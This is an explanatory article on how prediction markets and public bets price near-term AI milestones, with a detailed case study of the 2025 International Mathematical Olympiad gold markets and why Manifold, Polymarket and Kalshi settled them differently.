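# Public bets and retail prediction markets on near-term AI milestones

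## How do prediction markets and public bets on AI work?

In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event can be an election result, a cut in interest rates, or something an AI system or company does by a certain date, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or taking first place on a public ranking of models. People buy a claim when they think it is too cheap and sell it when they think it is too expensive, and observers treat the price as a forecast. A public bet needs only two people who disagree publicly, set odds and a deadline, and publish the terms.

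Prediction markets rest on an idea Friedrich Hayek put forward in 1945, that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007, scholars including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman recommended the markets as an aid to public and private decisions. Google, Microsoft and the CIA experimented with small internal ones. An essay in Asterisk (2026), by the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, tells this history and examines the two big public platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, where billions of dollars now change hands each month. AI is a small part of the business, since sport accounts for roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections for over 80% on Polymarket.

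### Reading a price

At one point in 2025, a Yes claim in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* cost 30 cents. (The IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students.) A buyer stood to gain 70 cents if an AI won gold before 1 January 2026 and to lose 30 cents if none did. If p is the chance of a win, the expected profit is 0.70p − 0.30(1 − p) = p − 0.30, so buying made sense for anyone who put the chance above 30%, and selling for anyone who put it lower. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people conventionally read 30 cents as an implied probability of 30%. That reading is imperfect because fees, money locked up until settlement and trading bots can all shift a price when nobody has changed their mind about AI.

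A claim also has two prices at any moment, one for buying and one for selling. Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell, and the highest offer to buy is usually below the lowest offer to sell. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a market on what the AI company Anthropic will be worth when it lists its shares. When $319,365 had been traded there, a Yes claim on the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a No claim cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3, which is 65.5%. Traders who put the chance between 62.7% and 68.3% could not expect to profit from buying either claim at those prices. Dealers who keep offers open on both sides earn money from this gap. In an example in *Designing Prediction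 Markets*, a dealer buys at 60 cents, sells at 65 and keeps the five cents.

People usually express wagers with each other as odds. At 10 to 1 against, someone who stakes $1 on an event wins $10 if it happens. If p is the probability of the event, the bet breaks even when 10p = 1 − p, so p is 1/11, or about 9% (not 10%, a common mistake). In general, odds of a to b against imply a probability of b/(a + b). If both people are betting for the money, the odds give only a bound on what each believes. In this example, the person betting on the event thinks its probability is above 9%, the other thinks it is below 9%, and either estimate could be far from 9%. People also make public bets to advertise a view, which makes the odds even weaker evidence of what they believe.

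### Manifold

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which mirrors the Wikipedia article. Its users trade in mana, a play currency that they cannot ordinarily exchange for cash. Anyone with an account can trade. Anyone can also create a market on any subject, which the real-money platforms do not allow.

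With so many small markets, a trader would often find nobody to trade with. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Manifold Markets' *Maniswap* explains how it sets prices. The program holds a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares. One Yes share and one No share together always pay one unit, so the program can turn each unit a trader brings into one share of each kind. It adds both to the pool, then gives the trader shares of the kind she wants until a product computed from y and n returns to its value before the trade.

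In the simplest version the product is y × n. Say the pool holds 3 Yes and 2 No, a product of 6 and an implied probability of 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends one unit on Yes. The pool becomes 4 and 3, the program removes 2 Yes shares to restore the product of 6, and the pool ends at 2 Yes and 3 No. She has paid an average of 50 cents a share and pushed the market from 40% to 60%. The version in use adds a weight. As Manifold Markets' *Guide to Market Types* describes it, the creator chooses an opening probability w, and the program holds a weighted product, y to the power w times n to the power 1 − w, constant. The implied probability P then follows:

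P = wn / (wn + (1 − w)y)

When w is one half, this reduces to the n/(y + n) of the example. When the two pools are equal, it gives w, so the market opens at the creator's estimate. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's post from October, describes the same program as still running the site's yes-or-no markets, with the weight shifting whenever somebody adds to the pool. One unit moved the toy market by twenty points because the pool held only five shares, and a single bettor can similarly move the price in any thinly funded market.

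Under the guide, which dates from Manifold's early years, the person who writes the question also settles the market, so traders who object have to argue with that person. The creator can declare Yes or No, pay out at a percentage in between, or cancel the market and reverse every trade.

### Polymarket

Polymarket takes real money and runs two exchanges. The larger, international one is not allowed to serve Americans. The company agreed to keep them off in 2022, when it settled charges by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, over running an unregistered market. It also bars users in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and some two dozen other places, according to its *Geographic Restrictions*. The second exchange opened to Americans at the end of 2025, after Polymarket bought a licensed exchange called QCEX. Garcia (2025), in *Battle for sports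 betting market heats up*, reported that it would start with sport and add other subjects later. Executives told Sweet (2026), in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, that it is kept separate from the international site.

Polymarket writes each question along with rules that name a settlement source and an end date and are meant to cover awkward cases. It warns traders that these rules, not the question's title, determine who gets paid. Its international site settles questions through the "optimistic oracle" of UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project. An oracle reports real-world events to a program on a blockchain, and this one is called optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it stands and the proposer gets the bond back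 with a reward. A challenger must post an equal bond, which starts a second round. If someone also challenges the second proposal, holders of UMA's token debate the outcome for a day or two and then vote over about two more days. A full dispute takes four to six days.

Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, puts the share of markets that settle without a vote at roughly 98.5%. The rest are a concern because votes are weighted by tokens held. In March 2025 one large holder controlled an estimated quarter of the vote on how to settle a market about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, and the market paid out Yes although no deal had been confirmed. Shepstone calculates that a majority of all tokens would have cost about $22 million in early 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. The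 real cost would be higher because buying that many tokens would drive up their price, but the gap is still large. Polymarket can also influence votes by publishing clarifications after trading has begun, and according to one analysis Shepstone cites, UMA's voters have never gone against one. On Polymarket's American site, staff decide the outcome without a vote.

### Kalshi

Kalshi also runs an order book for real money, but it has been under federal supervision from the start. It is a "designated contract market", the legal category for exchanges overseen by the CFTC. Foley & Lardner's *Prediction Markets Overview* notes that these exchanges list new contracts by self-certifying compliance, without CFTC approval. A question about AI may therefore be listed without an official having closely reviewed its wording.

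Residents of many countries can trade on Kalshi, which checks identity and country of residence at sign-up. Kalshi forbids people to trade on outcomes they can influence, though its examples are candidates and officials' employees, not the staff of AI companies. Within the United States, access depends on a legal fight over whether state gambling law applies to the exchange. By 18 November 2026, Kalshi had lost in three federal appeals courts and won in one, according to The Blaze's *Kalshi loses another circuit ruling* (2026). Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects that the Supreme Court will have to step in. The CFTC has sided with the exchanges against the states. In July, its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) stopped Kalshi from forcibly closing out certain trades involving Michigan residents. In November, it told exchanges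 to keep access open despite state court orders, as Keely (2026) reported in *CFTC Access Guidance Escalates Prediction Market Battle*. The dispute is over sports contracts, but a broad enough ruling could also apply to everything else on the site.

Kalshi writes its own contracts, names the source that will verify each outcome, and files the terms with the CFTC. Its markets team then decides who won. Ambiguous cases can go to an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the board, and the exchange may settle them at the last traded price. Traders can write to customer support but have no formal appeal. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at half-time. She danced on stage and perhaps mouthed some words. Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar, while Kalshi called the result ambiguous and paid them 26 cents. The payouts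 differed because the platforms had written different rules, and the same could happen with AI questions, including the olympiad markets.

### The AI questions on offer in 2026

Much of the money is bet on questions about AI leaderboards. Most of these questions are settled by the rankings on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LM Arena), a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into a strength score for each model, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), an explainer from a Brazilian sports outlet, follows Kalshi's year-end market on the Arena ranking. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes another Kalshi contract, which uses the coding average on LiveBench,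 a test whose operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. The contract covers nine companies, and if any other company tops the table, the claims on all nine become worthless.

Some other markets are based on a threshold, such as a minimum score for a company's next model. Others cover competition medals, release dates, legislation, or the announcement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Struct lists Polymarket examples from April 2026, and Solflare has a listing from about January that doesn't name the platform. The newest group of markets treats AI companies as investments. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) counted more than a dozen Polymarket markets on Anthropic's share listing alone.

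| Question | Platform and date | Price | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI at the end of 2026 | Kalshi, 14 August 2026 | Claude 66.2% | $8.72 million | Lance! |
| Top LiveBench coding average, 31 December 2026 | Kalshi, 27 August 2026 | Anthropic, near 60 cents | not given | 商傳媒 |
| Next OpenAI model debuts with a score of at least 1500 | Polymarket, April 2026 | 22% | unclear | Struct |
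| US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket, April 2026 | 28% | unclear | Struct |
| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 | not named, about January 2026 | 40% | $507,250 (all dates) | Solflare |
| AI wins olympiad gold before 2026 | Kalshi, 2025 | 30 cents | $88,019 | Kalshi |
| Timing of Anthropic's share listing | Polymarket, 28 October 2026 | not given | $6 million | The Korea Times |

Volume figures for these markets are inconsistent. An Asterisk essay found $25 million in total on markets about which lab would have the top model, in data running to early March 2026. Yet a copy on Accrue of the January 2026 monthly market alone shows $29.0 million, and February's shows another $22.5 million. The essay excluded whole categories of market as useless before counting, which might explain some of the gap, but the figures don't reconcile. Volume also doesn't measure how much thought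 went into a price. In the January market, $7.5 million, about a quarter of the total, was traded on the claim that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would have the best model, and that contract finished at zero.

The same author thinks poorly of these markets as information. Some of Kalshi's run for only a week, and in the author's view a ranking by popular vote is not a credible measure of which AI is best. (FutureSearch sells AI-made forecasts, so the author has a commercial interest in the comparison.)

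### Who bets

Nobody seems to have good data on who trades the AI questions in particular. "Retail crowd" here means the self-selected people who bet on platforms open to the public. Some of them are experts and most are not, though that claim is based more on how the platforms recruit than on any count of their users.

Polymarket's international site, where traders bet on American AI companies, officially bars Americans, but Sweet writes that they have regularly found ways in. Polymarket now blocks some addresses that belong to virtual private networks, services that disguise a user's location, and sometimes asks for proof of identity, as Gizmodo reported. The company's head of investigations told Reuters in August 2026 that evasion was not "a really prevalent issue." Reuters' *Exclusive-US agency is again probing if Polymarket broke 2022 settlement, sources says*, published in October,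 reports that the CFTC is investigating whether the company did enough to keep US users out.

Manifold's regular users probably follow AI more closely than the average sports bettor does. Its seed money came partly from a grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and its 2023 conference drew the pollster Nate Silver, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, though conference guests are not a representative sample of the traders. Some of the traders are AI systems. FutureSearch put AI forecasters on a play-money market in January 2024 and says that they beat most of the humans.

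The number of traders is also unknown. Millions of dollars in volume can come from thousands of people or from a handful trading large sums with one another. Asterisk raises the second possibility to explain why heavily traded markets are not always more accurate.

### Experts, superforecasters and Metaculus

Judging such a crowd requires comparing its forecasts with others, such as those of experts and superforecasters. Expert surveys question people chosen for their knowledge of the field, typically researchers, and report the median or spread of their answers. Superforecasters are generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they may know little about machine learning when they first see a question. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, which was based on tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

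Metaculus has features of both a panel and a market. Anyone can enter a probability on its website, and the site combines the entries into one forecast, with no buying or selling. In the Asterisk essay, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years but has had very little influence on institutions.

A survey median counts every respondent equally, however unsure they are, while a prediction market weights people by how much money they bet. People who agree with the current price have no reason to trade, so the price can depend heavily on a few traders. The argument for markets is that these traders may be well informed, but they may instead be rich and stubborn. Market prices can also change by the minute, whereas survey results may be months old by the time anyone reads them.

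### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but it also depends on how predictable the question is. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states f, her average score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which equals q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The second term is her own error. It is zero only when f equals q, so she does best by stating her true estimate. The first term depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 when the true chance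 is 70%, and about 0.05 when it is 95%. A group that answers easy questions can therefore score much better than a group that answers hard ones without being more skilled.

Calibration is a separate measure of whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Judging it takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show that a price of 30 cents was wrong. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but nearly useless by giving the long-run average for every question. Asterisk therefore used both measures on thousands of settled Kalshi and Polymarket markets, taking prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market ended. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. There was no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, which casts some doubt on the claim that more money makes prices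 more accurate.

A fair comparison between two groups requires questions with the same event, deadline and rules, put to both at about the same date. Such questions are rarer than they seem. In November 2026, as DeFi Rate explains, Polymarket was asking which company would have the best model at the end of the month, while Kalshi was asking which model would be on top. If another Anthropic model finished first, a bet on Claude Opus 5.5 would lose on Kalshi but a bet on Anthropic would win on Polymarket. For the end of December, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, so a change of leader between those times would settle two nearly identical bets in opposite ways. An Asterisk article found too few shared questions to compare the real-money platforms with Manifold and Metaculus.

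## What did bettors expect of AI at the olympiads?

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Graders mark each written proof out of seven, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants receive gold medals, so the score needed for gold depends on how hard contestants found that year's problems. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a preview of the 2025 contest by Greg Burnham.

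### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that the next few years would settle, and they chose olympiad mathematics. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build a system that wins gold, at 16% or more. Christiano first thought this was out of reach by 2025, but he settled on 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

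Christiano (2022) restated the terms of the bet that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, within the contest's time limits, at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them, and very roughly a 20% chance that one would win bronze or silver.

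The two men staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain "1 bit of epistemic credit". The number comes from Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. One doubling is one bit: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. Despite the unequal stakes, each man could expect to gain by his own estimate: Christiano 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, about 0.05.

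A reader objected that doubling the weight given to anyone's views because of one question was far too much. Christiano mostly agreed, since neither of them had thought about the olympiad for more than a few hours. But he said a gold medal would raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump in AI capability, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

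He gave 8% because he thought an AI could win gold without much originality if the problems happened to suit it, and it would have four contests in which to try. He thought software could probably solve most geometry problems, inequalities in three variables, and many functional equations (where the unknown is a function) and Diophantine equations (where the solutions must be whole numbers). The first problem of each day is often easy enough for software too. He doubted that a machine could solve hard combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement and tend to need an original idea.

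In 2025 Christiano estimated that a system with these strengths would win gold in 10 to 20% of years. That gives a 34 to 59% chance of at least one gold over four independent contests. An overall forecast of 8% therefore implies considerable doubt that anyone would build such a system in time.

Several readers thought his number was too low. One put gold at 30%, mostly on intuition. Another, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder competition, said a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad by solving the five easiest problems, but would have had no hope on the sixth, a combinatorics problem. AI systems got the same result at the 2025 olympiad, though they were general-purpose language models rather than the specialised solver he had in mind.

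### Manifold's price, 2022 to 2025

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, opened a market there as soon as Christiano published the terms of the bet. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out Yes if either party to the bet acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. By July 2025 it had drawn about 2,900 traders and 5 million mana in trades, a lot for a play-money site.

| Date | Price of Yes | What had just happened | Source |
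|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet on No | Christiano, comments |
| July 2024 | Jumps marked +20% and +30% | DeepMind reached silver | Manifold |
| Early 2025 | 81% to 85% | New reasoning models appeared | Manifold |
| 24 May 2025 | 82% | Google reported better proof-writing | Manifold |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | The contest was three days away | Manifold |
| After 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-level score | Christiano, comments |

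The first price was 58%, more than three times Yudkowsky's figure, and a single trader then pushed it down to 40%. That trader called No "a steal on the merits" but complained that the bet would tie up mana for years. Chen agreed that this was a problem and suggested possible remedies, including small interest-free loans and a fee on idle balances. Because one person could move the price by 18 points, it was weak evidence of what bettors as a group believed. A later reader remarked on the market's "odd behavior at first".

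The July 2024 jump came from the news that two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems, for 28 points and a silver-medal score. The first jump marked on the market page came with an article that leaked the news and was then retracted, and the second came with the official announcement, though the two may overlap. Even with a few more points, the systems would not have met Christiano's terms, because some solutions took up to three days. People had also translated the problems into formal language for them, but his terms allowed that. Traders were betting that within a year Google would make its systems fast enough and solve one more problem.

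Over the next few months OpenAI released reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. One trader pointed out that the first of them, o1, did well at competition mathematics without specific training for it. By early 2025 Yes was above 80%, and a commenter called the move to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". In February traders in the Manifold comments got excited about a paper reporting that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, but one of them then noticed that this was the system from the previous July. Some traders also bet heavily on No. One bought 10,000 mana of No during an argument over whether the market would resolve Yes if a new model solved the 2024 problems. Christiano then said that he would count only the 2025 contest.

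### Why the price fell before the contest

The first bad news for Yes bettors came from the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, held on 19 and 20 March. It has the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. Researchers gave the problems to the leading public language models, which all scored below 5%. These models had learned mathematics mainly from problems with short answers that a computer can check, and they wrote poor proofs. One trader thought the result should be "a big update" for AI enthusiasts on Manifold.

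But the main market was still at 82% on 24 May, so these scores alone can't explain the fall. Many Yes bettors had never been counting on large language models (LLMs). They expected AlphaProof to win, since it writes proofs in a formal language that software can check. In a comment visible on Manifold in early April, the same trader conceded that "LLMs were never the most likely avenue for this to be achieved." Language models' scores also improved quickly. In early April Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% on the same USAMO problems, though one trader suspected that it had seen them in training. In May Google announced that Deep Think, an enhanced version of the model, had solved a medium-hard one.

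Between 24 May and 12 July the price dropped from 82% to 45%. The most plausible reason is the lack of news about AlphaProof. Google had said very little about the system since the 2024 contest, and Epoch AI noted that Google had published no results for it on the USAMO or on the Putnam, the main American university competition. Burnham thought that Google might have stopped investing in AlphaProof or found further progress too expensive. If AlphaProof did not enter, a Yes depended on language models, and the best public ones could reliably solve only two of the six USAMO problems. Christiano had also specified when he would concede, which ruled out some of the looser ways the question could resolve to Yes. Traders rarely explain why they sell, so how much each reason mattered is a guess.

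Public models also did poorly in the next test. Just after the contest, MathArena, a project that runs models on new competitions, tried them on the actual 2025 problems. It gave them considerable help by having each model write 32 solutions to a problem and then choose one through a knock-out tournament. Marcus reported in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best by a wide margin, but no model earned even a bronze medal. In the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter recalled a market price of about 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. Another trader recalled roughly 26%, so the last price before the news is uncertain.

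### What the AI systems scored, and who graded them

On 19 July 2025, three days after the contest's second day, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The model worked within the human time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, and three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently before agreeing on the scores.

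Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. A version of Deep Think had solved the same five problems under the same time limits, also in ordinary language. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google had entered officially and OpenAI had not. The olympiad's coordinators therefore graded Google's proofs, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. Willison wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google had given its model good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on olympiad technique. Neither company's model solved problem 6, on which only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks.

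The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest. He worried that a team could submit the best of many attempts, or keep quiet if all of them failed. This concern applies more to OpenAI than to Google. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, still mostly trusted OpenAI's score, because the company had published the proofs and he expected somebody would already have spotted a serious error.

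### How Christiano conceded

Yes went to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The remaining doubt was about settlement, since one reader thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standard. Christiano then confirmed that an AI had succeeded, the market paid out Yes, and Yudkowsky earned his one bit.

Mowshowitz called the outcome not very clear-cut, because much of Christiano's scepticism had been about the hardest problem, and that forecast held up. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. But under Christiano's 2022 rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, a combinatorics problem, and both companies' models failed on it. The event Christiano had put at 8% happened, but an AI solving the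 hardest problem, which he had put at 4%, apparently did not.

Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained why he thought his numbers were low. He thought people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had been at the IMO in 2008), and he put progress in AI mathematics since 2021 at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also mentioned adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had gone through his opinions and picked the one he disagreed with most. An opponent who chooses this way will tend to find a forecaster's worst number, so losing on that question is weaker evidence about the forecaster's general judgement than losing on one drawn at random.

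### The 2025-only market and other olympiads

A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, relied on published reports rather than the two men's word. It covered only the 2025 problems and required reliable publications to report a gold-level score by 20 August. The AI could write its proofs formally or in ordinary language, but had to work within the human time limits and without internet access. The market was much smaller, with 216 traders and 150,000 mana of trading in its later copy. One trader, a bot, bid 10 mana on Yes when the price was 63%.

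The price there was 77% in early April, and two later copies, both from before the result, show 69% and then 52%. Since this market also fell, Christiano's conditions can't fully explain the fall in the main one. One trader noticed that real-money prices were about 30% when Manifold was near 70%, and another suggested that the real-money contracts had different rules.

Smaller markets covered harder achievements than a gold medal. Listings beside Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?* (the two companies tied) show 4% for an AI finishing first and 9% for a gold-level performance by a model published before the contest. The 9% question is hard to judge because Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, claimed two days after OpenAI's announcement that a public model could reach gold with a series of extra prompting steps. They made the claim after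 the problems were out, and as of early August nobody had independently verified it.

The prices for other subjects are nearly worthless as forecasts. By 22 July 2025, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had drawn 16 traders and 1,556 mana of trading across eight olympiads. Mathematics and informatics (competitive programming) had already resolved Yes. The evidence posted for informatics was a paper reporting that OpenAI's o3 had reached gold on the 2024 contest. For mathematics, Christiano had refused to count this kind of test on a past contest. Physics stood at 40%, biology at 36% and chemistry at 31%. The market's creator believed these were pen-and-paper exams. A trader replied that 20 of the 50 points in physics come from an experiment, and that an AI scoring zero there would have practically no chance of gold. The 40% price could therefore reflect doubts about AI's ability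 in physics or a guess about whether the creator would ignore the experiment.

### Does a price that was high, then low, then right show skill?

In February 2022 the market gave a better forecast than either Yudkowsky or Christiano. Its lower early price of 40% gives a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), against 0.71 for Yudkowsky's 16% and 0.85 for Christiano's 8%. But this is one event, and the price came from a handful of people in a market that had just opened. Oddly, the market's forecast got worse as the contest approached, with its score rising from 0.03 in May 2025, when the price was 82%, to 0.30 in July, when it was 45%.

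A swing like this can happen even when every price is a correct probability. Suppose that 82% was right in May, and let x be the chance that the price would later touch 45%. If it did, Yes would then have a 45% chance, and if it didn't, at most 100%. Therefore 0.82 ≤ 0.45x + (1 − x), so x is at most 0.18/0.55, or about 33%. The chance of falling to 45% and then ending in Yes is at most 0.45 times that, or about 15%, which is unusual but not enough to show that the traders were incompetent.

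The traders also had little information about the models still in the laboratory, though public test results gave them a fair picture of those on sale. OpenAI's result depended on techniques so new that it surprised many of the company's own researchers, according to Noam Brown, who worked on it. Wei, who led the effort, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he thought a gold in 2025 was really unlikely. However, Mikhail Samin, who says he bet in 2023 on a gold by 2027 at better than 70%, called the olympiad markets "incredibly underpriced". He said so after the result, when people who had lost similar bets had less reason to speak up.

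His complaint fits another series of forecasts better than it fits Manifold's price, which went up and down. Mowshowitz reproduces the median date that forecasters gave for an AI gold, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 the year after that and 2026 in July 2024. The date moved earlier every year, and a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should not all go the same way so predictably.

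Many of those who correctly predicted the medal were wrong about which kind of AI would win it. In his preview, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, and a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. Google won gold with a language model, and both companies' models solved problem 3. Burnham's case for AlphaProof was still reasonable, since a company called Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. A market on "any AI" pays the same whichever method wins, so Yes bettors could collect even if they had expected a different method to succeed.

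The models were also lucky with the problems. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the easiest 2025 problem 5 and the hardest 50. Five of the six problems rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. Only two other problems since 2000 had reached 50. In a more typical year, with two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four. That might still have won gold, because the threshold falls when the human contestants also struggle, but four solutions had been enough in only three of the previous ten years.

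## Why did the olympiad markets settle differently?

After OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level scores in July 2025, Manifold's main market paid out Yes. Polymarket ran a market with almost the same title, in which 929 traders exchanged about $1 million. Yes was nearly worthless there, at 0.1 cents, in the last trades that Struct lists. Traders on both sites had seen the same scores, but Polymarket, like Kalshi, had tied its contract to two contests that recognise only AI systems open to the public, and neither company had published its model.

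### What Polymarket and Kalshi required

Polymarket's contract would settle Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" at the olympiad by 31 December 2025. An AI could not literally do this, because only high-school students can enter. Polymarket named two settlement sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and a win in either was enough. Kalshi used similar wording and named the Grand Challenge's committee "and" XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, as its verifiers. If Kalshi meant "and" strictly, both had to confirm the win.

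In the IMO Grand Challenge, which the researcher Daniel Selsam was running by 2019, the AI receives each problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check. It must answer with a Lean proof that the software can check within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge takes. The AI gets the same 4.5 hours for each set of three problems as a human contestant, with no limit on computing power, but it gets no internet access and no partial credit. Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the olympiad, in a form that others can easily rerun. The rules are described as "only a preliminary proposal".

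XTX Markets sponsors the AIMO Prize. Its *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* promised $5 million to the first "publicly-shared" model that enters an approved competition and performs at gold-medal standard, and up to $5 million more for progress along the way. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, pointed out that the prize differs greatly from the Grand Challenge in using ordinary language for both the problems and the answers. The release deadline also differs. XTX Markets requires winners to have followed its sharing protocol by the time it awards the prize, so a company could in principle compete first and publish afterwards. The publishing requirements were extensive in the first competition, however, where teams had to release their code, methods, data and model parameters to win a progress prize.

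In a post reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that his model had achieved "a longstanding grand challenge in AI", but it had not met the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge. It kept to the time limit, and it satisfied the ban on partial credit because all its points came from complete solutions. But outsiders could not inspect or run the experimental model, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's entry failed on the same two points. The AIMO Prize would have accepted ordinary language, but it required the companies to enter an approved competition and share their models, which a $5 million prize was unlikely to persuade either of them to do.

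Attentive traders could have anticipated this. In 2021 Yudkowsky noticed the open-source rule and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make people judge the prediction false even when the technology existed. He left it out of his bet with Christiano. Rute (2024) explained in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* that Google's AlphaProof would not count for the AIMO Prize because it was not open source. But neither Polymarket's contract nor Kalshi's rules summary includes the words "open source", so traders had to check the contests' own rules to find the condition that mattered most.

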